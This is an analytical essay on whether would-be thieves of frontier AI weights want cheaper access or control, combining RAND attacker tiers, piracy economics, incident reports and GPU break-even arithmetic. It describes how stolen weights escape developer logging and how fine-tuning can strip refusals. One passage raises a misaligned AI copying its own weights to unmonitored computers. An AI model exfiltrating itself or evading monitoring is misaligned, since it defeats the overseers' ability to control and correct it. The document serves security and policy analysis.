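# Do would-be thieves of frontier AI weights want cheaper access or control of the model?

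## What model weights are and how legal access differs from having them

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small amount of software that does arithmetic with them. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The companies that build them usually keep the weights private and charge people to use the models over the internet. Anyone who stole the weights would have a working copy of the model. A great many people already use these models legally, so it is not obvious why a thief would want a copy, or whether cheaper and wider legal access would make fewer people want one.

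### Weights and inference

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks: layers of simple units, each of which takes in numbers from the layer before and passes a number on. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes, roughly,

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here f is a fixed function, each w sets how strongly the unit responds to one input, and b (the bias) shifts the total. To set w and b, a training program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and slightly adjusts each number in the direction that would have reduced the error. In its study of how to protect frontier models from theft, the US research organisation RAND (2024) counts both w and b as weights, which is the common usage.

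RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, puts the cost for leading models generally at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are the product of all this spending on computing power, data and research.

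Running the finished model is called inference. In a language model, the software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or parts of words (about four tokens to every three words). It turns the tokens into numbers, passes them through the model's layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Inference doesn't change the weights, so a copy works exactly as well as the original, and a developer whose weights are copied still has the model.

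According to RAND, someone who holds a model's weights needs only its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and enough computing power for inference to run it. An attacker might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, adds some skill in machine learning to the list, but calls these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights (Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, 80,000 Hours podcast interview, 2024).

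### Selling the use of a model without the file

Most developers sell access through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's program sends a request to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Those computers run the model and send back the answer, and the weights never leave them. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the full weights, so a developer can put an interface in front of them that resists copying. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, which limits how far the developer can isolate the machines that hold it.

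API access is one step on a longer scale described by Bengio and colleagues. The scale starts with fully closed models, which nobody outside the company can use. Next come models that people can reach only through a particular app, then API access, and then API access with fine-tuning, where the customer can train the model further for a specific need. After these come open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anybody may download and run. A few developers release everything, but most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense because the developer withholds the training code and data. Some also come with restrictive licences.

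Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in roughly the same position as a user of an open-weight model, but without permission and, on average, with a more capable model. The table compares that position with a paying customer's.

| | Paying API customer | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The models the developer chooses to sell, including new versions as they come out | The copied model at full strength, possibly one the developer does not sell, but no later versions |
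| Logging | The developer can record and monitor requests | The developer sees nothing |
| Refusals | The model's trained refusals, plus any filters on the developer's servers | No server filters, and further training can remove the trained refusals |
| Modification | Whatever fine-tuning the developer offers, if any | Any change the holder has the skill and computing power to make |
| Cut-off | The developer can close the account or withdraw the model | The developer cannot recall the copy |

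Some of these entries need qualifying. On capability, a customer usually buys the model together with an interface, tools and other software. A thief gets only the model and would have to build the rest. The thief also gets none of the fixes that a developer can roll out to every customer at once.

Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made their safeguards harder to bypass but that attackers still succeed at a high rate, so a person who wants a forbidden answer can sometimes get it through the API, without the weights. Having the weights makes the evasion lasting, since Nevo points out that neither monitoring nor guardrails bind a person who runs the model independently, because the developer's monitoring runs on the developer's machines and fine-tuning can remove the guardrails added in training.

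A thief who has the weights no longer depends on the developer but may still depend on another company. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, notes that people who run open weights can use their own machine or rent one from a cloud service. A thief who rents avoids the developer's logs, but the cloud company, like the developer, can close the thief's account.

People can have lawful reasons to want the things in the right-hand column. NTIA gives healthcare and finance as fields where it can matter that data never reaches the model's developer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which hosts AI models for others to download, analysed the evidence from a break-in to its systems by running the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face says one benefit was that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials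 it referred to left the company's systems. Hugging Face could lawfully get that kind of control over an open-weight model, but most people have no lawful way to get it over a closed frontier model.

### The comparison with music and film piracy

The case for cheaper access as a remedy for theft comes from entertainment. Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, argued in 2011 that piracy is almost always a problem of service rather than price. In his view, a pirate who offers a game anywhere in the world at any hour has a better product than a legal seller who locks it to certain regions or releases it months late. Many consumers later moved to convenient legal services. *As Streaming Reaches Flood Stage, Does It Stimulate or Depress Music Sales?*, a 2018 paper by the economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel, found that Spotify use displaced music piracy, but also displaced paid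 downloads. The argument holds only if the pirate wants the same thing the seller offers. This is roughly true of songs, because although a few people care about owning the file, most want to hear the recording, and the stream and the pirated copy sound alike.

The assumption may fail for AI models because the developer sells a model's answers, while a thief takes the weights that produce them. Someone who only wants answers, but finds them too expensive or cannot get an account, is much like the music pirate, and better service could well end their interest in a stolen copy. Even a free API would not satisfy someone who wants to work unobserved, retrain the model without its refusals, or be sure that no company can switch it off, because the requests would still go through the developer's computers.

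Most people who pirate a film download a copy that somebody else made, with almost no effort, but the first thief of a set of weights has to break into a company or already work there. If the weights then leak, the people who download them are more like ordinary pirates.

### Who could steal weights

RAND's 2024 study sorts possible attackers into five levels, called operational capacity categories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reprints the definitions. The budget given for each level is the most an attacker at that level would spend on one operation.

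| Level | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers, and better hackers attacking at random | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists; also insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
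| 5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

Budgets alone understate what attackers at the upper levels can do. Attackers at level 4 also have legal cover and the means to intercept communications, and the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 operations at that level a year. RAND warns that states reuse the tools they build, so each additional attack costs them much less than developing the capability did.

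RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates at level 3 because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although insiders have far less money and expertise and start with access to sensitive systems. Nevo uses a calculation to show why insiders are hard to rule out. If 50 employees can read the full weights, the company is 98% confident in each one, and their choices are independent, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance that at least one is not. The 98% figure is assumed and real employees' choices are not independent, but the calculation shows how small doubts about each employee can add up to a large risk across the group.

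These levels rank attackers by ability, and it would be a mistake to infer motive from them. Nevo says attackers at the lower levels usually want money or do it "for the lols", but level 3 alone includes extortionists, terrorists, corporate spies and employees with a grudge. State groups at level 4 steal commercial secrets and try to take down power grids. Two operations with the same staff and budget could respond in opposite ways to a cut in the price of model access.

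Ability matters to the piracy comparison because people who struggle to pay an API bill probably have only the resources of level 1 or 2, and according to Nevo, capable companies can usually detect and stop attacks of that kind. Most of those best able to steal a frontier model are organisations that could easily afford to pay for access, provided they can get an account. An insider short of money would be an exception.

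### What the public record contains

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Two news searches on 6 December 2026 found no confirmed theft from a frontier developer since then. This was a light check, but it would probably have caught a well-publicised case. Earlier leaks of models that their developers were already sharing fairly freely are not counted here, because they were not theft in the strict sense.

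Other incidents in 2026 came close. In September, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's private code (International Business Times, *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI*, 2026). This was a security test, and private code is a different asset from the weights. In October, criminals broke into Fireworks AI, which is not a frontier developer but runs and customises models for other businesses. The data they reached included a few customers' unfinished weights (杨, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 2026).

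Impregnable defences don't seem to explain the lack of a confirmed theft either. RAND matches each level of attacker with a security level that would probably stop it. A company at level 3 should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, and accounts of its findings differ slightly. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3, while *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts them at or just below it. By either account, neither company has the protection RAND thinks necessary against a leading state's ordinary operations.

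A state that had already stolen a set of weights would have every reason to keep it secret, and the victim might not know. RAND notes that most of the long-running intrusions typical of state groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to Russian foreign intelligence, the attackers spent about 14 months inside government and company networks before they were caught. Nevo is confident about what attackers at levels 1 and 2 do, because defenders see tens of thousands of examples a year, but describes "huge uncertainty" about the top levels.

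The public record is fairly good evidence that amateurs and opportunists have not been stealing frontier models, but weak evidence about whether states have. No thief of frontier weights is publicly known, so no thief's behaviour can settle the question of motive. Any answer has to start from what a given group could gain from the weights that it could not get by paying for access.

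## How to test whether price or control drives a thief

To find out what a group could gain only from the weights, we can imagine that the developer offers its model through an API to anyone in the world, free and without usage limits, but keeps its ordinary logging and refusals. Would the group still want the weights enough to steal them?

A thief who answers no wanted the model's output, but something about the legal offer kept them from buying it. If that was the price, their demand is price-driven, and a low enough price will end it. If they would have paid the going price but the developer refused to serve them, perhaps because of the country they live in, their demand is availability-driven, and a price cut won't help until they can open an account. A thief who answers yes has control-driven demand, because they want to work unobserved, alter the model or stop depending on its developer.

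The imagined offer must include the model the thief wants, even if that model is not on sale. In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee sees "decent value" in stealing a model its developer still keeps in-house, if the model greatly speeds up AI research. A thief who would be satisfied with using that model through an API is availability-driven, even though nobody can buy such access. A foreign laboratory that would never send its research plans to a competitor's computers is control-driven.

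*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of research on copying models by sending them queries, draws part of this distinction. It gives fees and daily query caps as reasons to want a copy, and free unlimited access would remove both. It also describes attackers who need to see inside a model to prepare another attack, such as designing inputs that the model will misread. An API doesn't give them that view at any price. However, these are assumptions about a hypothetical attacker rather than findings about real thieves.

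### Ransom, publication and resale

Some thieves would still steal if access were free, even though they don't care about controlling the model. Extortionists are the clearest case. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig (2026) described ransomware for attacking AI systems that encrypts about 180 types of file. Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, reports that the targets include the common formats for model weights, and that Sysdig found no function for copying data out. Sysdig estimates that a victim would spend $75,000 to $500,000 per model to repeat the training done since the last backup, and this expense gives the attacker leverage. An extortionist doesn't have to run the model, and the price of API access doesn't affect what the victim will pay to get it back. Other extortionists copy files and threaten to release them, so their leverage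 comes from the victim's wish for secrecy.

Somebody might also steal weights to publish them, believing that everyone should have them. Free API access would not satisfy this person, because the weights would still be private. Banerjee mentions such activists but thinks states are unlikely to do the same, because being identified as the thief would hurt a state diplomatically. Economists have met a similar puzzle in entertainment piracy, where people share files without payment. Kiema (2008), in *Commercial piracy and intellectual property*, suggests that they may do it because they identify with other members of the network. Belleflamme and Peitz (2010), in *Digital Piracy*, a review of the economic theory, admit that the literature typically leaves uploading unexplained, because uploaders take a legal risk and get no direct benefit.

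Demand from thieves who plan to resell depends on what their customers want, so the test should be applied to the customers. If they want cheap answers, free legal access would leave the thief with no buyers. Banerjee doubts that such a business would be profitable even now, because a thief running a public API would lack the developer's computing power and economies of scale. But free access would not reduce demand from a government that wanted to run the stolen weights in secret.

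### When legal access is the better bargain

The test can be turned into a rule with four quantities, all measured over the same period and in the same currency:

- V is what the model's capability is worth to a given user.
- p is the price of legal access.
- k, the control value, is what unmonitored use, freedom to modify and independence from the developer are worth to that user.
- c is the full cost of stealing the weights and running the model, including the risk of punishment.

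Legal access leaves the user with V − p, and theft leaves the thief with V + k − c. Legal access therefore wins when

V − p > V + k − c

V cancels, and rearranging gives

p < c − k

For a hobbyist with V = 100, k = 5 and c = 30, theft is worth 100 + 5 − 30 = 75. Legal access at a price of 40 is worth 60, so the hobbyist steals. At a price of 20 it is worth 80, so the hobbyist subscribes. The hobbyist prefers subscribing whenever the price is below c − k = 25.

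For an intelligence agency with V = 100, k = 500 and c = 200, theft is worth 400 and free legal access only 100. The threshold price is 200 − 500 = −300, so the developer would have to pay the agency 300 to use the API to make the two options equally attractive. Whenever k exceeds c, theft is worth more than legal access even if access is free.

Because V cancels, a thief who finds the model enormously useful is no harder to win over to legal access than one who finds it mildly useful. V does affect whether theft is worthwhile at all, which requires V + k to be greater than c. This is the only comparison available to someone the developer refuses to serve. For a person with the hobbyist's figures in a country without service, theft is worth 75 and the alternative is worth nothing, even if subscribers elsewhere pay only 10. Once that person can subscribe for 10, legal access is worth 90, so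 they no longer have a reason to steal.

The rule also explains why better legal services could work against music piracy. In the standard models that Belleflamme and Peitz review, the original has quality q and the pirated copy usually has lower or equal quality. A copy that is no better than the original has a k of zero or less, so as long as copying costs something, the seller can always beat it at some positive price. Belleflamme and Peitz allow for exceptions. Songs sold with copy protection would not play on some devices while pirated ones would, and pirated films often came out before the DVD. The seller could fix both problems by changing the product, but an AI developer can't do the same for a thief who wants to escape its logs unless it gives up the logs.

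*Managing Digital Piracy* (Sundararajan, 2003) works out a set of prices that leaves every customer indifferent between buying and pirating. For a would-be thief of weights, that price is c − k. A developer would find it hard to charge each thief a separate price. Even if a general cut to 25 stopped the hobbyist, it could leave the developer worse off, because it would also reduce revenue from customers who were never going to steal. Belleflamme and Peitz describe the seller's choice as one between deterrence, a price low enough that nobody copies, and accommodation, a higher price with some piracy.

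The inequality uses the same V on both sides, so it ignores the new versions that only a paying customer gets. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that missing these updates matters if countries are competing over who has the best models, although a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where they would have been. It matters much less to someone who wants to do a specific kind of harm that the stolen model can already help with. The simplest correction is to subtract the value of the missing updates from k.

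The rule also assumes that a thief rationally weighs costs and benefits. Belleflamme and Peitz note that this view of piracy doesn't explain why so many people break copyright law but obey other laws that are no riskier to break. One proposed explanation is that file sharing carries no stigma. Breaking into a company does, and most people's reluctance to do it makes c so large that they would not steal weights at any API price. The price might matter only to the few who are willing to steal.

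### Open-weight models as a third option

So far the thief has had to choose between an API without control and a stolen model with it. An open-weight model also gives control, and anyone can download it lawfully. To include it, split c into r, the cost of running the model, and T, the cost and risk of the theft itself. Let g, the capability gap, be what the user loses by having the best open-weight model instead of the frontier one. If the two models cost about the same to run, the options are worth

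theft: V + k − r − T

open-weight model: V − g + k − r

V, k and r appear in both lines, so theft wins only when

g > T

Suppose the agency's cost of 200 is 150 to run the model and 50 to steal it. Theft is still worth 400. If the open-weight model is nearly as good, with a gap of 20, it is worth 100 − 20 + 500 − 150 = 430, and the agency has no reason to steal. If the gap is 80, the open-weight model is worth 370 and theft is the better choice.

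The agency's very high control value didn't affect that result, because the agency gets control either way. Control therefore explains the theft of a frontier model only when combined with superior capability. For the same reason, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would be worth much to a buyer while open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers think open-weight models are helping China close its gap with the US.

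The gap g in this inequality is the loss to a particular user, which benchmark scores don't measure. A fraudster who needs fluent emails may lose nothing by using an older model. An agency searching for unknown software flaws might lose a great deal from a small difference in ability. For attackers who want to study a particular model to learn how to fool it, another model of equal ability could be nearly useless, which would make g almost as large as V.

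Besides the hackers' wages, T includes the risk of arrest or retaliation, and possibly the loss of a later chance to steal. Banerjee suggests developers would tighten their security after a theft, so attackers might get only one chance, but also says it would be no surprise if they got many. If there is only one chance, stealing this year's model means giving up next year's, and a patient thief may prefer to wait.

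### The price of using a model and the cost of building one

When people say that thieves steal AI models to save money, they may mean the price of using a model or the cost of building their own. Developers can cut the price of use, which is p in the rule, but that doesn't change the cost of building a model.

*Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, says that an attacker may want to use a model without paying for each query, and that theft is attractive as long as it costs less than retraining. The comparison with retraining suits a company that would otherwise build a model, but not a person who merely wants answers, since they would never train a frontier model and have a far cheaper lawful alternative in the API.

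For a would-be builder, let B be the cost of building an equivalent model. Building gives the same capability and control as theft, so theft is cheaper whenever T is less than B, whatever the API's price. If a model would cost a rival $200 million to train and $10 million to steal, theft would save it $190 million even if the developer gave access away. Nevo points out that direct training costs leave out talent and infrastructure, so an actual thief would probably save more than the training bill. This rival is control-driven under the test, despite its commercial motive, because free use of somebody else's model would not give it a model of its own.

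The saving may not carry over to the next model, because a thief who learns little from the weights would have to steal again to keep up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them. Banerjee thinks weights reveal the architecture but not much else, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents and the thief can extract the secrets by questioning it.

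Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is a way to reduce B without taking any weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six Chinese AI firms did this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Cheaper access would make those outputs cheaper to collect, so it could reduce demand for stolen weights while increasing distillation.

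### Signs of each motive

Nobody can run the test on a real thief, so an investigator has to infer the motive from what the thief took and how they used it. The table lists behaviour that would point towards each motive.

| Motive | Would free and open access end it? | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Yes | Uses the model as ordinary customers do; takes keys or accounts, or buys them at a discount; activity falls when prices fall |
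| Availability | Yes, because it is open | Pays the list price or more through an intermediary; is in a place or business the developer won't serve; stops once service opens |
| Control | No | Copies the file despite having legal access; has the hardware to run it; retrains the model to remove refusals; seeks unreleased models |
| Ransom | No | Encrypts files or threatens to release them; names a deadline and a contact address |
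| Publication on principle | No | Releases the whole file to everyone and asks for nothing |

The theft of API keys is the easiest of these signs to misread. In LLMjacking, criminals use stolen keys or cloud accounts to run AI models at the victim's expense, and Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for such credentials. These thefts don't show that the thieves want only free answers and have no interest in weights, because keys are much easier to get. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, the security company GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 keys and other secrets for AI services that had leaked into public code on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than a year earlier. The weights of a frontier model sit behind a company's defences and, as RAND notes, take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to spot.

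Under this rule, stealing a key reveals little about a thief's motive. A key that costs s to obtain is worth V − s to the thief, who will prefer it to the weights whenever k is less than c − s. With c at 200 and s at 1, any thief who values control at less than 199 takes the key. That choice shows only that control was worth less to the thief than the extra cost of getting it, so the thief may still have wanted it a good deal. A stolen key even provides a little control, because the developer's records attribute the thief's use to the key's owner.

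The type of key a thief uses is sometimes further evidence of motive. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of models such as R1. A thief who uses a stolen key to run a model that anyone can download probably wants free computing power.

Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. Those charges show how much thieves use when somebody else pays. They might buy only a small fraction of it themselves, so heavy use doesn't prove unmet demand at the legal price either.

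Undetected thefts also bias the record of known cases. A thief who wants to extort the victim has to contact them, and one who wants to release the weights has to publish them, but one who wants unmonitored use can stay hidden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 price-driven thefts and 20 control-driven ones happen in a year, and that victims notice 90% of the price-driven thefts and 5% of the control-driven ones. The record would then contain 90 price-driven cases and one control-driven case, so price-driven theft would appear 90 times as common when it is actually five times as common. Long-undetected intrusions such as SolarWinds make such a bias likely, though nobody knows how big it is.

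One thief can also have several motives. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who took over other people's AI models and used them both to steal credentials and to mine cryptocurrency. A company that can't get an account may want ordinary access and also want to retrain the model. Suppose that, for this company, V is 100, k is 50 and c is 80. Theft is worth 70, so free access, worth 100, would be enough to stop it. If better hacking tools then cut c to 40, theft is worth 110 and free access no longer works. The company wants the same things as before, but it has gone from availability-driven to control-driven because stealing became easier. A judgement about a group's motive can therefore go out of date when the defences change.

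Thieves' claims about themselves may also be unreliable. When someone leaked material from the video game Grand Theft Auto VI in August 2026, the leaks came with a manifesto and a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke). *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026) reports that security researchers recognised a familiar extortion method. Thieves may also invent the theft itself. In November 2026 a ransomware gang listed the chipmaker NVIDIA on its extortion site and started a ten-day countdown, but *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the gang provided no stolen files or technical evidence. Such a listing shows that a gang wants money, even if it has nothing to sell.

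The most informative case would be a thief who already had good legal access and stole the weights anyway. If ransom and publication can be ruled out, the theft implies that the thief valued control (k) at more than the extra cost of stealing and running the model instead of buying access (c − p). Suppose a company could have met its needs with $1 million of API use but spent $10 million on stealing and running the model. Control must have been worth more than $9 million to it. An investigator can make this calculation without knowing how useful the company found the model, but does need reasonable estimates of both costs.

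## Whether stolen weights are cheaper than paying

A thief who has the weights still has to pay for enough hardware to hold the whole model before getting any answers, while an API customer pays only for the requests they make. Below a certain volume of use, running a stolen model therefore costs more than buying API access, even if the theft cost nothing.

### The break-even volume

A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 TB. To run it, a thief has to fit it in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run neural networks, with room left for requests in progress. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would take thirteen. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a thief would probably need sixteen.

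In mid-October 2026 H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals and had a median advertised price of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price the thief pays

16 × $2.74 × 8,760 hours ≈ $384,000 a year

Nvidia's newer H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory. Spheron, a cloud company, calculates that eight of them can hold Kimi K2.6, a one-trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with about 128 GB to spare. Renting eight H200s for a year costs about $378,000, including electricity, at the on-demand rate of $5.40 per GPU per hour in Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing*.

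The legal price depends on the mix of tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cache reads, which are input tokens that Anthropic has recently processed and stored. A request with 8,192 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about 10.6 cents, or $11.50 per million tokens, input and output combined. If 90% of the input comes from the cache, the average falls to a little over $5. That share is realistic for AI agents, which send the same text repeatedly. In *Kimi K3 from day zero* (2026), the hosting company Umans reports almost 90% reuse when it replayed agents' traffic. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, so the same request averages about $5.75 per million tokens without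 caching.

At $5 per million tokens, $380,000 buys 76 billion tokens. Anyone who needs fewer than that in a year spends less buying tokens than hosting the model. Sacra describes a project in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological data for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens. A thief would have to run a search of that size every day of the year to break even.

Very few customers spend close to that much. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic's 40 million or so smaller customers spend about $230 a year on average.

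### Whether the hardware could produce enough

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, measured about 974 tokens per second on each H200 running Kimi K2.6, with requests of the size used above and each user receiving 30 tokens per second. At that rate, eight H200s running day and night would process about 246 billion tokens a year. The break-even volume of 76 billion tokens is 31% of that.

Newer chips do better. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* gives 3,449 tokens per second for each B200, or 870 billion tokens a year for eight B200s. Nebius charges $8.50 an hour for a B200, or about $600,000 a year for eight.

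A thief who wants to resell access would compete with some sellers in China who already offer foreign models far below the official price, and with people who resell stolen API keys and pay nothing for computing. The last two rows of the table therefore assume that the thief has to sell at a tenth of the official price. Each entry gives the number of tokens per year needed to break even, with the share of the hardware's capacity this would use in brackets.

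| Price per million tokens | Eight H200s | Eight B200s |
|---|---|---|
| $11.50 (Fable 5.2, nothing cached) | 33 billion (13%) | 52 billion (6%) |
| $5 (Fable 5.2, 90% of input cached) | 76 billion (31%) | 120 billion (14%) |
| $1.15 (a tenth of $11.50) | 330 billion (134%) | 520 billion (60%) |
| $0.50 (a tenth of $5) | 760 billion (309%) | 1,200 billion (138%) |

A reseller charging a tenth of the official price can't break even on H200s, because the machines can't process enough tokens. It could break even on B200s at $1.15, but only with enough customers to keep the machines 60% busy around the clock.

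The capacity figures come from single requests with little to reuse. Caching would let the same machines handle more, so the percentages for $5 and $0.50 are too high, though it is hard to say by how much. Other features of the tests make running stolen weights look cheaper. SemiAnalysis stored the weights at about half a byte per parameter, which speeds up the work, and it warns that its per-chip figures for some multi-server arrangements count only part of the chips.

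### Idle time and model size

A thief who rents by the year pays the same rent whether the machines are busy or idle, so utilisation (the share of capacity in use) matters as much as the price of the chips:

cost per million tokens = hourly rent ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

An H200 at full load handles about 3.5 million tokens an hour, so at $5.40 an hour, a million tokens cost $1.54. They cost $3.08 at half load and $15.40 at a tenth of full load, which is more than Fable's uncached price.

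Renting by the hour avoids paying for nights and weekends, but a lone user would still pay more than the API charges. Eight H200s cost $43.20 an hour. One person receiving 43 tokens a second, the fastest rate in SemiAnalysis' comparison, would get through about 1.4 million tokens in that hour, which would cost between $7 and $16 through the API. The machines become economical only when they serve many requests at once.

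Interruptible machines partly solve this problem. Nebius rents H200s from $0.79 an hour to customers who accept that it can take them back, and the price can change every 15 minutes. A thief who got that price all year would pay about $55,000 for eight H200s and break even at 11 billion tokens. This might suit someone with a large batch of work and no deadline, but it would be a poor way to run a service that customers expect to be online.

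These figures assume a trillion parameters, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates size from a model's answers to obscure factual questions, since larger models store more obscure facts. The method's 90% range extends about threefold in either direction, so a model estimated at three trillion parameters could have anywhere from one trillion to nine trillion. At eight H200s per trillion parameters, renting the hardware would cost between $380,000 and $3.4 million a year. At $5 per million tokens, the break-even volume would be between 76 billion and 680 billion tokens a year.

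A model's size affects the minimum cost of running it more directly than the cost per token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion. The thief needs enough memory for all of them, but the computation per token depends mainly on how many are used.

### Engineers, software and the next model

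Umans' experience running Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot published in July 2026, is probably the closest legal equivalent to running stolen weights. Umans had no agreement with Moonshot and started from the public download, 1.56 TB of weights. Its first working setup used sixteen B200 GPUs and could safely handle only two agent sessions at a time.

After tuning, Umans' sixteen B200s levelled off at around 430 output tokens per second, or about 3,950 tokens per second in total when input is counted. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* gives 3,976 for each chip. The tests differed, since Umans cleared the cache before every round and SemiAnalysis simulated coding agents, but a newcomer still shouldn't count on reaching benchmark speeds.

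At Nebius' prices, the sixteen B200s would cost $1.19 million a year and about $9.60 per million tokens at full load, only a little less than Fable's uncached price. Umans then found that eight B300s, a later chip with more memory, could produce 907 output tokens per second, which lowers the cost to about $2.50 per million tokens. Umans needed experienced engineers and a week of experiments to work out which machines to use.

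A thief might also lack the software to serve the model. Two open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, supported Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot released it. Nobody would have prepared such support for a stolen closed model, so if its architecture was unusual, the thief would have to write the code or steal it along with the weights. Banerjee thinks an attacker able to take the weights has probably taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets too.

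Employing one engineer, at an assumed $300,000 a year in salary and other employment costs, raises the annual bill for running the eight H200s from $380,000 to $680,000. At $5 per million tokens, break-even is then 136 billion tokens a year, or 55% of capacity.

The thief also has limited time to recover these costs. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 at $10 and $50 per million tokens, according to the software company Apidog. By November Anthropic had released two successors, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 cost a fifth less than Fable 5.1 and scored 49.1% on a test of agentic coding, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1. Someone who had stolen Fable 5.1 would then have been running a weaker model than the one on sale and saving less on each token. The old weights would still work, but the thief might want to replace them after about five months.

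### Banerjee's argument about undercutting the developer

Banerjee's list of reasons to steal weights includes two reasons not to, as a commenter on the post noticed. Banerjee doubts that weights reveal much to AI researchers, and doubts that a thief without the developer's economies of scale, such as Russia trying to compete with OpenAI on price, could profit from a public API.

The remaining reasons are removing a model's safeguards to misuse it, selling the weights to another state, getting a model before its release, and publishing it on principle. Banerjee adds that the thief might be the model itself, if a misaligned AI copied its own weights to unmonitored computers. None of these reasons is cheaper access. Banerjee describes the list as hastily written, so the omission proves little, but the arithmetic also suggests that saving money isn't a motive for most users.

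Banerjee is right at least that economies of scale favor large operators. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* reports that each chip in a 72-chip rack-scale system processes 5,601 tokens per second, about 62% more than a B200 in a smaller server. Large buyers probably also pay much less for their chips. SemiAnalysis assumes a B200 costs between $1.73 and $2.60 an hour, whereas Nebius charges $8.50 and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a market price of $9.52 in late November.

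The developer also has room to cut its prices. According to its share prospectus, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Sacra puts third-quarter revenue at 1.72 times computing costs. Computing costs cover more than answering customers' requests, so answering them must cost less than these figures.

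But a thief only has to sell below the developer's price, not match its costs. Fable's price has to help pay for training, research and salaries, which a thief doesn't have to fund. If Fable were the size of Kimi K2.6 and a thief sold it at half price, $5.75 per million tokens, eight fully occupied B200s would bring in about $5 million a year and cost $600,000 to rent. By Umans' figures for a model nearly three times as large, computing at full load would still cost less than half the selling price.

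Anthropic could cut its prices in response, but it would have to cut them for everyone. Halving prices in the third quarter would have reduced its revenue by about $8.5 billion if usage had stayed the same, so it is unlikely to do that because of one small reseller. But it cuts prices regardless of resellers, which would shrink the thief's margin over time. It estimates that reductions between the second and third quarters lowered its revenue by about $600 million.

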